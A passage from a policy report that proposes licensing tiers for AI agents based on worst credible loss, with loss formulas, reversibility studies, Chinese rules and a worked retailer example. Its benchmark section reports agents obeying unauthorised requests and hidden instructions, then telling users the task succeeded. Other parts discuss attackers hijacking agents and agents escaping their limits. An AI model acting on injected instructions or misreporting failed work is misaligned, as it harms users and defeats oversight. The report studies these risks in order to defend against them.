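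Cyberattacks and loss of control call for rules on both operators and developers. An operator licence can restrict which systems an agent may enter, which limits the damage if a law-abiding company's agent behaves badly. Criminals won't apply for a licence, so developers also have to make their models hard to misuse and protect them from theft. For agents that escape their limits, California's recommendations include tested shutdown procedures and a state power to order an immediate shutdown.

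SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Compute is more useful for regulating developers than for licensing operators. Before anyone knows what a model can do, a regulator can use compute to identify which developers must run expensive tests. Anthropic's proposal uses a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations and covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. This would exempt small companies, including one that used distillation to build a dangerous model cheaply. ControlAI would forbid certain dangerous capabilities in models of any size, which would cover that company, but the regulator would first have to find out about a model that its developer never had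 to declare.

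## Estimating the damage an agent's action can do

The damage an AI agent might do depends on how likely it is to take a harmful action, how much harm would remain after any repair, and how much the agent can reach. Multiplying the three gives an average loss, but there are few reliable figures for the likelihood, and the average doesn't show the rare large losses that matter most for licensing.

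### A formula from bank lending

A bank estimates its loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would fail to recover, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this method to AI agents. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names. Their formula is:

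expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability covers one task. It depends on the hazard h, which is the chance that any single step is harmful, and on T, the number of steps the agent takes before somebody checks its work:

probability = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Here (1 − h)^T is the chance that every step is harmless. Severity is the harm to each record, account or other unit within reach, after allowing for repair:

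severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

recoverability = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

Suppose an agent tidies a company's customer records, and a harmful action would corrupt every record it can reach. The figures in this example are invented. Each step has a 0.05 percent chance of being harmful, and a task takes 200 steps. Rebuilding a corrupted record by hand costs $150. Staff have an 80 percent chance of noticing the problem before the last good backup expires, and a 90 percent chance of restoring the data if they do. Recoverability is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

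| | Agent can reach 10,000 records | Agent can reach 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action per task | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Average loss per record after repair | $42 | $42 |
| Expected harm per task | About $40,000 | About $400 |
| Loss if repair fails | $1.5 million | $15,000 |

The company could roughly halve the first agent's expected harm either by raising the chance of detection from 80 to 95 percent or by checking the agent's work every 100 steps. Limiting the agent's access to 100 records would reduce the expected harm by 99 percent, and may also be the easiest change if the agent only needs a few records at a time.

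Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability of harm, although they write that the increase is more than proportional. The probability rises from 9.5 percent at 200 steps to only 18.1 percent at 400 because some of the tasks that go wrong in the second half have already gone wrong in the first. The increase could be more than proportional if early mistakes made later ones more likely, but the formula uses the same hazard for every step.

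The formula also uses only the probability that at least one harmful action occurs. Over 10,000 steps, the agent in the example would almost certainly take at least one, and would take five on average. The extra actions may not matter for the customer records, since the first mistake corrupts them all. But an agent that makes payments could lose more money each time, so its operator should multiply the damage per action by the expected number of harmful actions instead.

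The hazard is the hardest figure to estimate because harmful actions are rare and attackers look for methods that past data don't cover. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and don't solve the problem of estimating real ones. If the hazard in the example were one-tenth as large, the expected harm would fall by about 90 percent, but the loss from a failed repair would still be $1.5 million.

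### Whether anyone can undo the action

Recoverability depends partly on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into classes, ranging from actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as looking up a balance, to irreversible actions, which have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

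The same paper gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the agent's tools, so it is known before the task begins. This would suit a licensing authority, which has to decide in advance. But a single ratio can hide one disastrous step among many harmless ones, and the chance of repairing the damage can change after the authority decides.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran controlled experiments with files, databases, web browsers and Git, a system that tracks versions of code. Recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. For example, restoring yesterday's copy of a price list would also erase any corrections staff made this morning.

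Waghmare and Sufi also assigned 536 tools to five classes of reversibility. Their rules use the inputs to a tool call, since the same email tool might save a draft or send it. Tool makers' own labels differed from the new ratings for 118 of the 481 tools that allowed a comparison. A reviewer working with AI approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched. The new ratings are a draft, so the disagreements don't show who was right, but they suggest that an authority shouldn't simply accept a tool maker's label.

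Even imperfect ratings can be useful. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to an action. A guard based on reversibility would have held back that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing caught 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. However, 29 attacks is a small sample.

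Sometimes the agent itself would have to repair the damage. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, tests recovery separately from competence at the original task. An agent that updates a database well might still restore it badly, so its success rate on ordinary work is poor evidence that it can make repairs. An operator who claims a 90 percent chance of repair should therefore have rehearsed the repair.

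### Why the average hides the worst cases

If repair either worked completely or failed completely, the company in the example would lose nothing on about 97 percent of tasks and $1.5 million on the rest, so it would never lose $40,000 on a task.

The average is also easy to underestimate, because an attack can raise all three factors at once. An attacker who takes control of an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence to delay repair, and looks for extra access. Nagaraj and Lee compare this extra access to an undrawn credit line, which borrowers tend to use just before they default. An agent's reach should therefore include permissions it holds but doesn't normally use.

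In a simulation of 500,000 customer-service sessions, each with 12 steps that could do harm, 3 percent of sessions are attacked. An attack raises the chance that each step does harm from 0.4 to 18 percent, lowers recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25, and multiplies reach by 2.5. An attacked session therefore has a 91 percent chance of at least one harmful action, compared with 5 percent for an ordinary session.

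Multiplying the separate averages of the three factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average in the simulation is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. Attacks account for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions. The inputs are invented, so the ratio doesn't apply to any real agent, but multiplying averages would underestimate the loss wherever the factors rise together. An operator can avoid this error by estimating the loss separately for ordinary conditions and for attacks, then weighting each estimate by how often it expects those conditions.

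The estimate also depends on the statistic used. Suppose an agent loses $80,000 in 5 of every 1,000 tasks and nothing in the others. The average loss is $400, and an operator could truthfully report that 99 percent of tasks lose nothing. But the average loss in the worst 1 percent of tasks, known as the expected shortfall, is $40,000. Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall because it captures large losses that a limit on the 99th-percentile loss would miss. These figures all describe a single agent, so they don't account for the possibility that agents sharing a model may fail together.

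### Why harms don't add up to one number

Adding up different kinds of harm requires a price for each, and the choice of price can change which agent ranks as more dangerous. Suppose one agent could lose $40,000 and another could expose the medical records of 500 patients. At $50 a record, the second agent could do $25,000 of damage, which ranks it below the first. Raising the price to $150 a record brings that damage to $75,000 and reverses the ranking.

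Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between money, exposed records and breaches of the rules, and that setting one only hides a value judgement. This may be too strong, since governments put a money value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to improve, and people can object to a value that is published. A price doesn't make the harms interchangeable in practice, though, because a company can refund a mistaken charge from its reserves but can't use them to make a leaked medical record secret again.

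An authority could instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm and require an agent to meet all of them. An agent's lack of access to money would then not offset the risk from its access to patient records. The European drone rules take a similar approach, basing their requirements on whichever is higher, the risk on the ground or the risk in the air.

Separate limits still require someone to decide how many exposed records should be treated the same as a $1 million loss. The US insurance minimums for buses and fuel tankers show what can happen when nobody makes that kind of comparison. It would help for the authority to list a few pairs of harms it considers about equally serious and check that both harms in each pair fall in the same tier.

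### When detection and repair aren't enough

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, an operator can bring an irreversible harm within its limit only through prevention, which means making the action impossible for the agent. No amount of detection or repair is enough. In their example, the operator will accept an average loss of $2,500 in the worst 1 percent of tasks, but an irreversible event costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59 percent of tasks.

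The proof is easiest to see with 10,000 tasks. About 59 of them include an irreversible event, and the worst 1 percent consists of 100 tasks. Even if the other 41 lose nothing, the average loss across the 100 is at least:

59 × $50,000 ÷ 100 = $29,500

This is more than ten times the limit. Better backups and faster detection would reduce other losses but not this one. An operator can do the calculation before building the agent, using only the minimum cost of the event, its probability and the limit. In the cheapest acceptable design that Nagaraj and Lee found, prevention removed about 99 percent of the dangerous actions, although it was the most expensive measure per unit.

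The conclusion that only prevention works depends heavily on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action in time, and follows almost directly from it. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that sends emails without approval, since a reviewer who reads the log later can't take an email back. It is less reasonable for payments that wait in a queue for an hour before the bank sends them, because a reviewer could cancel them during that hour.

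Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this limitation. If review blocks some share of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls by the same share. In their example, blocking 90 percent would leave about $3,000, still above the limit, and blocking 92 percent would bring it just below. But the $50,000 was only a minimum cost. In their simulation, which included larger losses, the worst 1 percent of tasks averaged about $148,000 in losses, so review would have to block more than 98 percent of irreversible actions to meet the limit.

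Reviewers may struggle to reach that level. In a related simulation where review could stop irreversible actions, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still ended in one. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a year would have about 660 irreversible losses.

A stronger objection is that the proof wrongly assumes limits on reach, like repair, have no effect on irreversible losses. If a bank refuses to let an agent send more than $500 a day, the agent can't irreversibly lose more than that from the account each day. Such a hard limit is surely a form of prevention, even though the agent can still make payments.

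The theorem therefore supports restricting an irreversible action only when it would do more damage than the operator or the public can accept. In that case, the operator should remove the permission, cap it, or require approval before the action takes effect. An unwanted birthday email is also irreversible, but it does too little damage to need these restrictions.

### Scoring agents without exact figures

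Most operators can't fill in the formula with real numbers, so several organisations and researchers have proposed simpler scores. IMDA lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure:

- how much error the use can tolerate, and how many important business processes depend on it
- whether the agent can access sensitive data, with more risk if it remembers the data between sessions
- whether it can access outside systems
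- whether it can change data or only read it, and how wide a range of actions it can take
- how easily someone can reverse its changes, which is harder if they create an obligation such as a sale

IMDA doesn't assign points or weights to these factors, so assessors can use their judgement, but two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

Dayos, a company whose case study appears in IMDA's guidance, devised its own way to score the types of request an IT agent handles. It rated each type by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Scoring types of request separately makes sense, because one agent may do both trivial and dangerous work. But Dayos rated password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an intruder, changing it again won't undo what the intruder read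 or sent in the meantime.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a whole agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the systems it can access, the scale of potential harm, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. A score of 3 on any dimension makes the agent high risk. If the scores were only averaged, an agent that could do irreversible harm but scored 1 on everything else would average 1.17 and look safe.

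The rule prevents a serious danger from disappearing in an average, but it puts very different agents in the same group. For example, an agent that has long-term memory or runs without supervision is high risk even if it can do little damage. ARC also calculates an average to help separate low from medium risk, but under the published rules the average never changes the result, because a low-risk agent must score 1 on everything and any agent with an average of 1.5 or more must have at least one 2 or 3.

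*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) uses a third, much simpler method, which assigns a severity level to each tool call. Level 1 calls are reversible and stay with the user, such as changing a setting. Level 2 calls send something away from the user or remove it, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. Level 3 calls move money or send a password or other credential.

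The table shows the three methods applied to the meeting summariser and the invoice payer. The ARC scores are illustrative, and another assessor might reasonably choose different ones.

| | Meeting summariser | Invoice payer |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's impact factors | Mostly low, but higher if meetings are confidential | High for error tolerance, outside access and reversibility |
| ARC average | 1.4 | 2.1 |
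| ARC highest score | 3, for running unattended | 3, for authority, system access, scale and reversibility |
| ARC result | High risk | High risk |
| Lia and Dipta's level | 1, for saving a summary | 3, for sending a payment |

ARC gives both agents the same result, although its averages differ. The severity levels separate them, and software can assign a level to every call. But payments of $5 and $5 million are both level 3, because the levels don't include reach. A more useful score for licensing would combine the type of action with the largest amount of money or number of people it could affect, and count autonomy only in the estimate of likelihood.

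### Agents aren't reliably more careful when the stakes are higher

Lia and Dipta's results give little reason to expect agents to take more care with dangerous actions. If agents did, a scheme based on severity might be unnecessarily strict. Lia and Dipta tested 16 models on 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, where they had planted everyday problems. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to a particular word, and a friend who has no authority to change the request emails to suggest a different one.

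The first two rows below show how often agents carried out the request in an unauthorised message. The third shows how often they mishandled an error that left it unclear whether an action had worked, for example by paying again without checking.

| Planted problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from someone other than the user | 45.9% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| Instruction hidden in a record | 16.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
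| Error with an unclear result | 43.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% |

Agents followed another person's request almost as often when it involved money or credentials as when it involved a reversible change. They were somewhat more cautious at level 2, but their compliance didn't fall steadily as severity rose. With unclear errors, they did worse at the higher levels. An authority therefore shouldn't assume that a lower likelihood will offset a higher severity.

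The results also show that in 53 percent of the runs in which an agent read another person's request, the agent acted on it and told the user that the task had succeeded. An operator who relies on the agent's own report would not detect these failures, so an estimate of recoverability should assume some independent check, such as an alert from the bank.

The models behind these averages behaved very differently. When all the problems were present at once, GPT-6 Astra followed the unauthorised request in 19 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 54 percent. Lia and Dipta told the agents to work alone and never ask for confirmation. Agents that can consult their users might do better, though few of the tested agents took the other safe option, which was to stop and explain the problem.

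### How often agents take irreversible actions

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who had connected Claude models to their own software. It used Claude to rate each call based on the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point.

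Claude classified 0.8 percent of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, for 80 percent. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent.

Even if only 0.8 percent of calls are irreversible actions, many tasks could include one. If these calls were spread randomly across tasks, a task with 200 calls would have an 80 percent chance of including at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain agents, with customer service agents making many and coding agents almost none. Anthropic couldn't group the calls into sessions, so its data don't show how many agents would need stricter requirements.

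The sample also leans towards work that is easy to undo. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code. Every call counts equally, so a large payment counts no more than one edit to a file, and long tasks with many small edits count more than short ones. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in finance or customer service.

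Using Claude to rate the calls let the researchers cover almost a million of them, but it introduced errors that are hard to measure. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none, so the 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper limit. Involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones, which may reduce the chance of catching a mistake in time.

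Claude also couldn't see everything that determines the damage. It gave automated cryptocurrency trading an average risk of 2.2 out of 10, below the 3.6 for providing fire safety information and responding to fires. The researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and many of the riskiest calls appeared to be security tests. The possible loss from a real trade also depends on the account balance, which the operator or the exchange would know but which may not appear in the tool call.

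The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, before OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers, and come from only one model provider. Anthropic also didn't measure how often people successfully undid the actions that Claude classified as reversible. A licensing authority could ask operators to log each attempted repair, its duration and its cost. The worked example could then use a measured figure instead of the assumed 0.72.

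## Setting the tiers and what each one requires

A licensing scheme could sort AI agents into a few general tiers by the largest loss each could credibly cause, and add endorsements for hazards such as moving money. China's national policy on agents already describes tiers, and a company in Singapore has sorted its IT requests into three. A licensing authority would need to correct some of the placements in both systems, neither of which is a licence based on possible damage.

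### China's two ways of sorting agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on AI agents. In the Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and wide permissions create risks of leaked data, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

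Point 6 of the Opinions, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, sorts decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users must also keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

A shopping agent might compare prices on its own, ask before placing an order, and leave any decision to borrow money to the user. But point 6 gives no examples of its own and no test for deciding which class a decision belongs in. Having the final say also helps users little after an irreversible action, such as a payment that has already settled.

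Point 11 sorts agents by where they work and what effects they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as testing, filing (registering details with the authorities) and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

The examples of lower-risk fields are entertainment and office work. Paying invoices and deleting customer records are both office work, so an agent that could ruin a company might face only self-assessment, unless regulators classed its work as finance. The two points are also separate, because point 6 does not reserve more decisions for people when the agent works in a hospital than when it plans holidays. A licensing scheme could connect the two points by requiring human approval for the actions that could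 do the most damage.

### What is binding in China

The Opinions don't directly bind operators. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls them guidelines. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a Legal 500 guide for lawyers, calls them a policy document and explains that agents' legal duties come from older rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

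Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, describes the Opinions as a binding regulation that took effect on 15 July. Nair has probably confused them with separate rules on human-like AI companions, which took effect that day, according to Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

Four Chinese measures sort AI systems or agents in some way, but only some of them have legal force:

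| Measure | Status | What leads to stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review rules, March 2026 | Binding | High autonomy where safety or health is at risk, among other triggers |
| Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | Policy document | Sensitive sector or key industry |
| Grading standard, July 2026 | Draft | Probability and severity of harm |
| Notice on devices with agents, November 2026 | Conditions on an existing device licence | An agent preinstalled on a phone, tablet or wearable |

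The ethics review rules come closest to a binding tier based on consequence. As Legal 500 explains, organisations developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health must submit them to outside experts for review. An agent that could only lose money would probably not meet that description.

The draft standard would cover more kinds of harm. It has five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", and an application takes the strictest level that applies to any part of it, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). The draft describes how to grade an application, but a licensing scheme must also set out what each grade requires.

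The November notice, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has more immediate effect because it works through a licence that phone makers already need. Devices with preinstalled agents must pass a check that the agent and device work together properly and an assessment of fraud risk, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). If a device changes significantly, the manufacturer must tell the ministry and have the device retested. Experts must also assess the plan for an online update before the update reaches users, according to 经济参考报's *工信部将加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026).

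The headline of *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026), on the People's Daily website (人民网), compares the new rules for agents preinstalled on phones to needing a certificate before starting a job. But the licence is for the device, and the reports don't describe stricter tests for an agent that can make payments than for one that can only set alarms.

More rules are likely. A new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, according to the legal commentary *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (赵, 4 December 2026). Li reports that financial regulators are drafting guidelines that would require a bank's risk committee to approve high-risk uses of AI. Other measures are voluntary, such as the pact on agents that 20 Chinese organisations announced in November (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). China therefore has binding duties for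 some agents but apparently no binding tiers for agents in general.

### Three tiers at one company

Dayos, which sells software agents to businesses, replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent. Its account of the change is a case study in version 1.5 of IMDA's voluntary framework. Dayos used its scores for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review to set three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
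|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Acts once the user confirms, without an engineer |
| 30% | Updates to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

If Dayos received 1,000 requests a month, engineers would approve about 300 and handle 100 themselves. The company reports that retiring the old system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs. These results are encouraging, but Dayos sells the platform that its agent runs on. It doesn't report error rates or the findings of its biweekly audits of the automated requests.

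Dayos automates access requests but doesn't let the agent change permissions. The boundary between these tiers is unclear, because granting someone access usually means changing their permissions. Dayos may count only routine access as a request. A licensing authority would have to define such terms, or an operator could put a dangerous action in a low tier by giving it a harmless name.

The feasibility of human review is also hard to score. If nobody can realistically check an action, that could be a reason to automate it fully or to forbid it. Dayos doesn't explain which way its scoring works. A licensing scheme should put damaging actions that are impossible to review in a higher tier.

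### How many tiers to have

With more tiers, requirements can match damage more closely, but there are more boundaries to dispute. Suppose the losses agents could cause range from $10 to $10 million. Six tiers could each cover a tenfold range, such as $1,000 to $10,000, while three tiers would each cover a hundredfold range.

Estimates of damage will often be wrong by a factor of three or more. If agents were spread evenly across the six tenfold ranges, estimates three times too high would put about 40 percent of them in the wrong tier under the six-tier scheme and about 16 percent under the three-tier scheme. Each mistake would matter more under the three-tier scheme, however, because the requirements would differ more from one tier to the next.

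A new scheme should probably start with three or four tiers, since the authority would have little experience estimating losses. Tiers with the same requirements should be merged, and a tier that contains almost no agents isn't useful. Liu and colleagues applied their three-tier ARC framework to typical examples of seven kinds of agent, and put four in the highest tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest.

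The lowest cutoff affects the authority's workload most. The share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026, according to survey data reported in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026). If every such company had to apply for a licence, examiners would spend most of their time on agents that could do little harm.

### Worst credible damage or expected damage

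An agent's tier should depend on the worst damage it could credibly cause, which an authority can estimate from the agent's permissions without knowing how often it will fail.

One workable rule is to treat a loss as "credible" if a single fault, or a single attacker taking control of the agent, could cause it before someone would notice and stop it. The operator could subtract the effect of a safeguard only if it works independently of the agent and the operator has tested it. A spending cap enforced by the bank would qualify, but an instruction in the agent's prompt would not.

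Under this rule, the operator could ignore the chance that a fire destroys the backups on the same day the agent deletes a database. It would still have to account for an attacker using the agent to delete both, because an extortionist would have a strong reason to do that. Backups would therefore count as a safeguard only if the agent can't delete them.

Expected damage is still useful for pricing insurance. The amount of cover can rise smoothly with the worst credible loss, even if the other requirements change at fixed cutoffs.

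### Whether one dangerous permission should raise the whole agent's tier

Under ARC, a single high score puts the whole agent in the highest tier. Liu and colleagues accept that this could discourage useful products. They give the example of software that listens to medical consultations, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards.

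The rule works only if the scores are accurate. ARC's scale gives 3 points for full authority to carry out transactions, yet in the worked examples a typical transaction agent gets only 1 for authority and 1 for reversibility, and is placed in the middle tier. A question-answering agent that leaves every decision to a person goes in the highest tier because it may read regulated data. A licensing authority that published examples like these would encourage operators to underrate agents that make payments.

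The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks need stricter limits than reversible ones. But its examples of irreversible tasks range from deleting a database to sending an email outside the organisation, so irreversibility alone is a poor reason to raise an agent's tier.

A permission should raise the whole agent's tier if the damage it allows exceeds the current tier's limit. This applies even if the agent rarely uses the permission, because an attacker who controls the agent can use anything it has access to. Some requirements can still apply only to the dangerous action. For example, an agent that reads files all day and deletes one a week needs approval only for the deletion.

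An operator could also split the work between two agents with separate credentials, so that only one of them needs the stricter licence. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow permissions over a single all-powerful one. But if the low-tier agent can instruct the high-tier one, an attacker who controls the first may be able to use the second. ARC deals with this by giving every multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it.

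### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is an illustration, with cutoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Its general tiers depend on recoverable loss, meaning loss that money can compensate for, such as stolen funds, wasted staff time and the cost of rebuilding data.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible loss | Up to $1,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $10 million | Over $10 million |
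| Licence | Not needed | Operator declares that it meets the rules; authority makes spot checks | Authority reviews the evidence first | Not available |
| Testing | Operator's choice | 3,000 runs without a serious failure | 30,000 runs, with an outside tester | – |
| Insurance or reserves | None | Equal to the worst credible loss | Equal to the worst credible loss | – |
| Incident reports | None | Within 7 days | Within 24 hours, including near misses | – |

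The first version of the scheme would offer no Tier 4 licences, much as California doesn't yet allow driverless trucks to carry hazardous cargo. The authority could open the tier later, once it had evidence from Tier 3. Dayos similarly plans to reconsider which requests it withholds from its agent as safeguards improve.

Some harm isn't recoverable, such as an injury or a leaked medical record. Endorsements cover these harms, along with hazards that need their own tests:

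| Endorsement | Needed if the agent can | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend or commit more than $1,000 before anyone would notice | Tests with fake invoices and altered bank details; a cap that the bank enforces |
| Personal data | See sensitive records about anyone, or ordinary records about more than 1,000 people | Tests with impostors; a limit on records opened per hour |
| Outside communication | Write to more than 100 people a day outside the organisation, or publish | A limit on recipients; a delay during which staff can cancel |
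| Live software systems | Release software or delete data in systems that people are using | A rehearsed restoration; a person's approval for each deletion |
| Physical equipment | Control machinery, vehicles, doors or similar equipment | Trials in simulation; a stop control that works without the agent |

An agent that needs any endorsement also needs at least a Tier 2 licence, just as a small truck carrying chlorine needs a driver with a commercial licence. An agent that could kill or seriously injure someone needs a Tier 3 licence, however small the financial loss. The trigger for personal data depends on both type and quantity, like the placard rules for trucks. Even one medical record counts because it can do serious harm, while ordinary contact details count only in bulk.

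The authority would set these triggers by judgement, and some will look arbitrary, since a message to 90 people can do more harm than one to 110. But the triggers for money and outside communication would exempt most people whose personal assistant answers a few emails and orders groceries. The authority could adjust the triggers once it had incident reports.

### Four agents on one model

Suppose an online retailer with 2,000 employees runs four agents on the same model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that agents sharing a model may share its weaknesses, and says each therefore needs its own authorisation and monitoring. The table shows what the illustrative scheme would require of each agent.

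| | Meeting summariser | Password-reset agent | Payments agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read transcripts of project meetings and save summaries | Reset up to 50 staff passwords a day | Pay up to $500 at a time and $5,000 a day | Delete the live customer database and its backups |
| Worst credible loss | $500 | $1,000 | $35,000 | $2.5 million |
| Tier | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
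| Endorsement | None | None | Money | Live software systems |
| Testing | Retailer's own checks | Retailer's own checks | 3,000 runs, including attempted fraud | 30,000 runs on a copy of the database, with an outside tester |
| Approval | None | The employee confirms | A person approves each new supplier | Two people approve each deletion |
| Logging | Summaries kept with transcripts | Account, time and requester | Every tool call, stored where the agent can't change it | The same, with alerts to staff as the agent works |
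| Spending cap | No access to money | No access to money | $500 and $5,000, enforced by the bank | No access to money |
| Insurance or reserves | None | None | $35,000 | $2.5 million |
| Incident reports | None | None | Within 7 days | Within 24 hours, including near misses |

A misleading summary might waste about 12 hours of staff time, or roughly $500 at $40 an hour. The employees who attended the meeting can correct the summary from the transcript, so the retailer's own checks are enough. If the folder also held transcripts of meetings about employees' illnesses, the summariser would need a personal data endorsement and therefore a Tier 2 licence.

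Each mistaken password reset locks an employee out for about half an hour. Fifty of them cost:

50 × 0.5 hours × $40 = $1,000

The employees would complain the same day, so the loss would not grow. This agent is exactly at the Tier 1 limit because the retailer has capped it at 50 resets. Without the cap, it could lock out all 2,000 employees at a cost of $40,000.

The retailer checks its bank account once a week, so an attacker who controlled the payments agent could spend the full daily limit for seven days:

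7 × $5,000 = $35,000

This estimate assumes that having a person approve new suppliers prevents none of the loss, because a fake invoice that fools the agent may also fool the person. The $500 limit on each payment doesn't reduce the total either, although it forces the thief to make 70 payments, any of which might attract attention. Much of the loss would be the retailer's own money. A scheme meant only to protect other people could require less cover for that part, but suppliers and employees would also suffer if the account were empty.

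Testing is mainly useful for the payments agent's ordinary mistakes. Passing 3,000 runs would suggest a serious failure rate below one in 1,000. At ten payments a day for 250 days a year, that rate means at most two or three bad payments a year, costing up to about $1,250. Having a person approve every payment to prevent a loss of that size would make little sense.

The database agent needs much more. Without backups, a disastrous deletion would cost the retailer an estimated $200,000 a day for ten days, plus $500,000 to rebuild its records, for a total of $2.5 million. Suppose the agent does 5,000 maintenance jobs a year. Even after 30,000 clean test runs, it could make such a deletion once in 10,000 jobs, or once every two years. Testing alone can't make this agent safe enough, so two people must approve each deletion.

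Approval works only if the approvers pay attention. If 1 percent of the database agent's jobs involve a deletion, the approvers will get about one request a week and should have time to examine it. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly approvers respond and how often they overrule the agent. Approvers who accept every request within a few seconds probably aren't reviewing the requests.

An operator may decide that some of this supervision isn't worth paying for. Tomašev and colleagues point out that close monitoring of high-consequence tasks can make a human worker cheaper than an agent. The retailer could let the agent identify old data and have an engineer delete it, so that the agent does most of the work without having permission to delete anything.

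### What happens when one permission changes

Suppose the retailer takes away the database agent's power to delete backups. The agent can still delete the live database, but engineers have rehearsed restoring it and can finish in six hours. The retailer would lose a quarter of a day's income, or $50,000, and spend $10,000 re-entering recent orders. The worst credible loss falls from $2.5 million to $60,000, and the agent moves from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

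| | With power to delete backups | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible loss | $2.5 million | $60,000 |
| Tier | 3 | 2 |
| Test runs | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| People who approve each deletion | 2 | 1 |
| Insurance or reserves | $2.5 million | $60,000 |

The model, its instructions and its test scores are the same in both columns. The agent keeps its live software endorsement, which requires a person to approve each deletion. That rule still matters because 3,000 test runs can't rule out a rate of one mistaken deletion per 1,000 jobs. At 5,000 jobs a year, that rate could mean five shutdowns a year, costing $300,000 in all.

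A change in permissions can also move an agent to a higher tier. If the retailer raised the payments agent's daily limit to $50,000, a thief could take $350,000 in a week and the agent would need a Tier 3 licence. The retailer could stay in Tier 2 by checking its account every day, which would limit the loss to $50,000. Raising the limit on each payment from $500 to $5,000 would leave the agent in Tier 2 if the daily limit stayed the same.

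Operators should need the authority's approval to widen an agent's permissions past a cutoff, but should only have to report narrowing them. Changing the model leaves the tier the same, but it may affect how often the agent fails, so the operator should repeat the tests. China similarly requires manufacturers to report and retest devices after major changes.

### Why the password-reset agent is in the wrong tier

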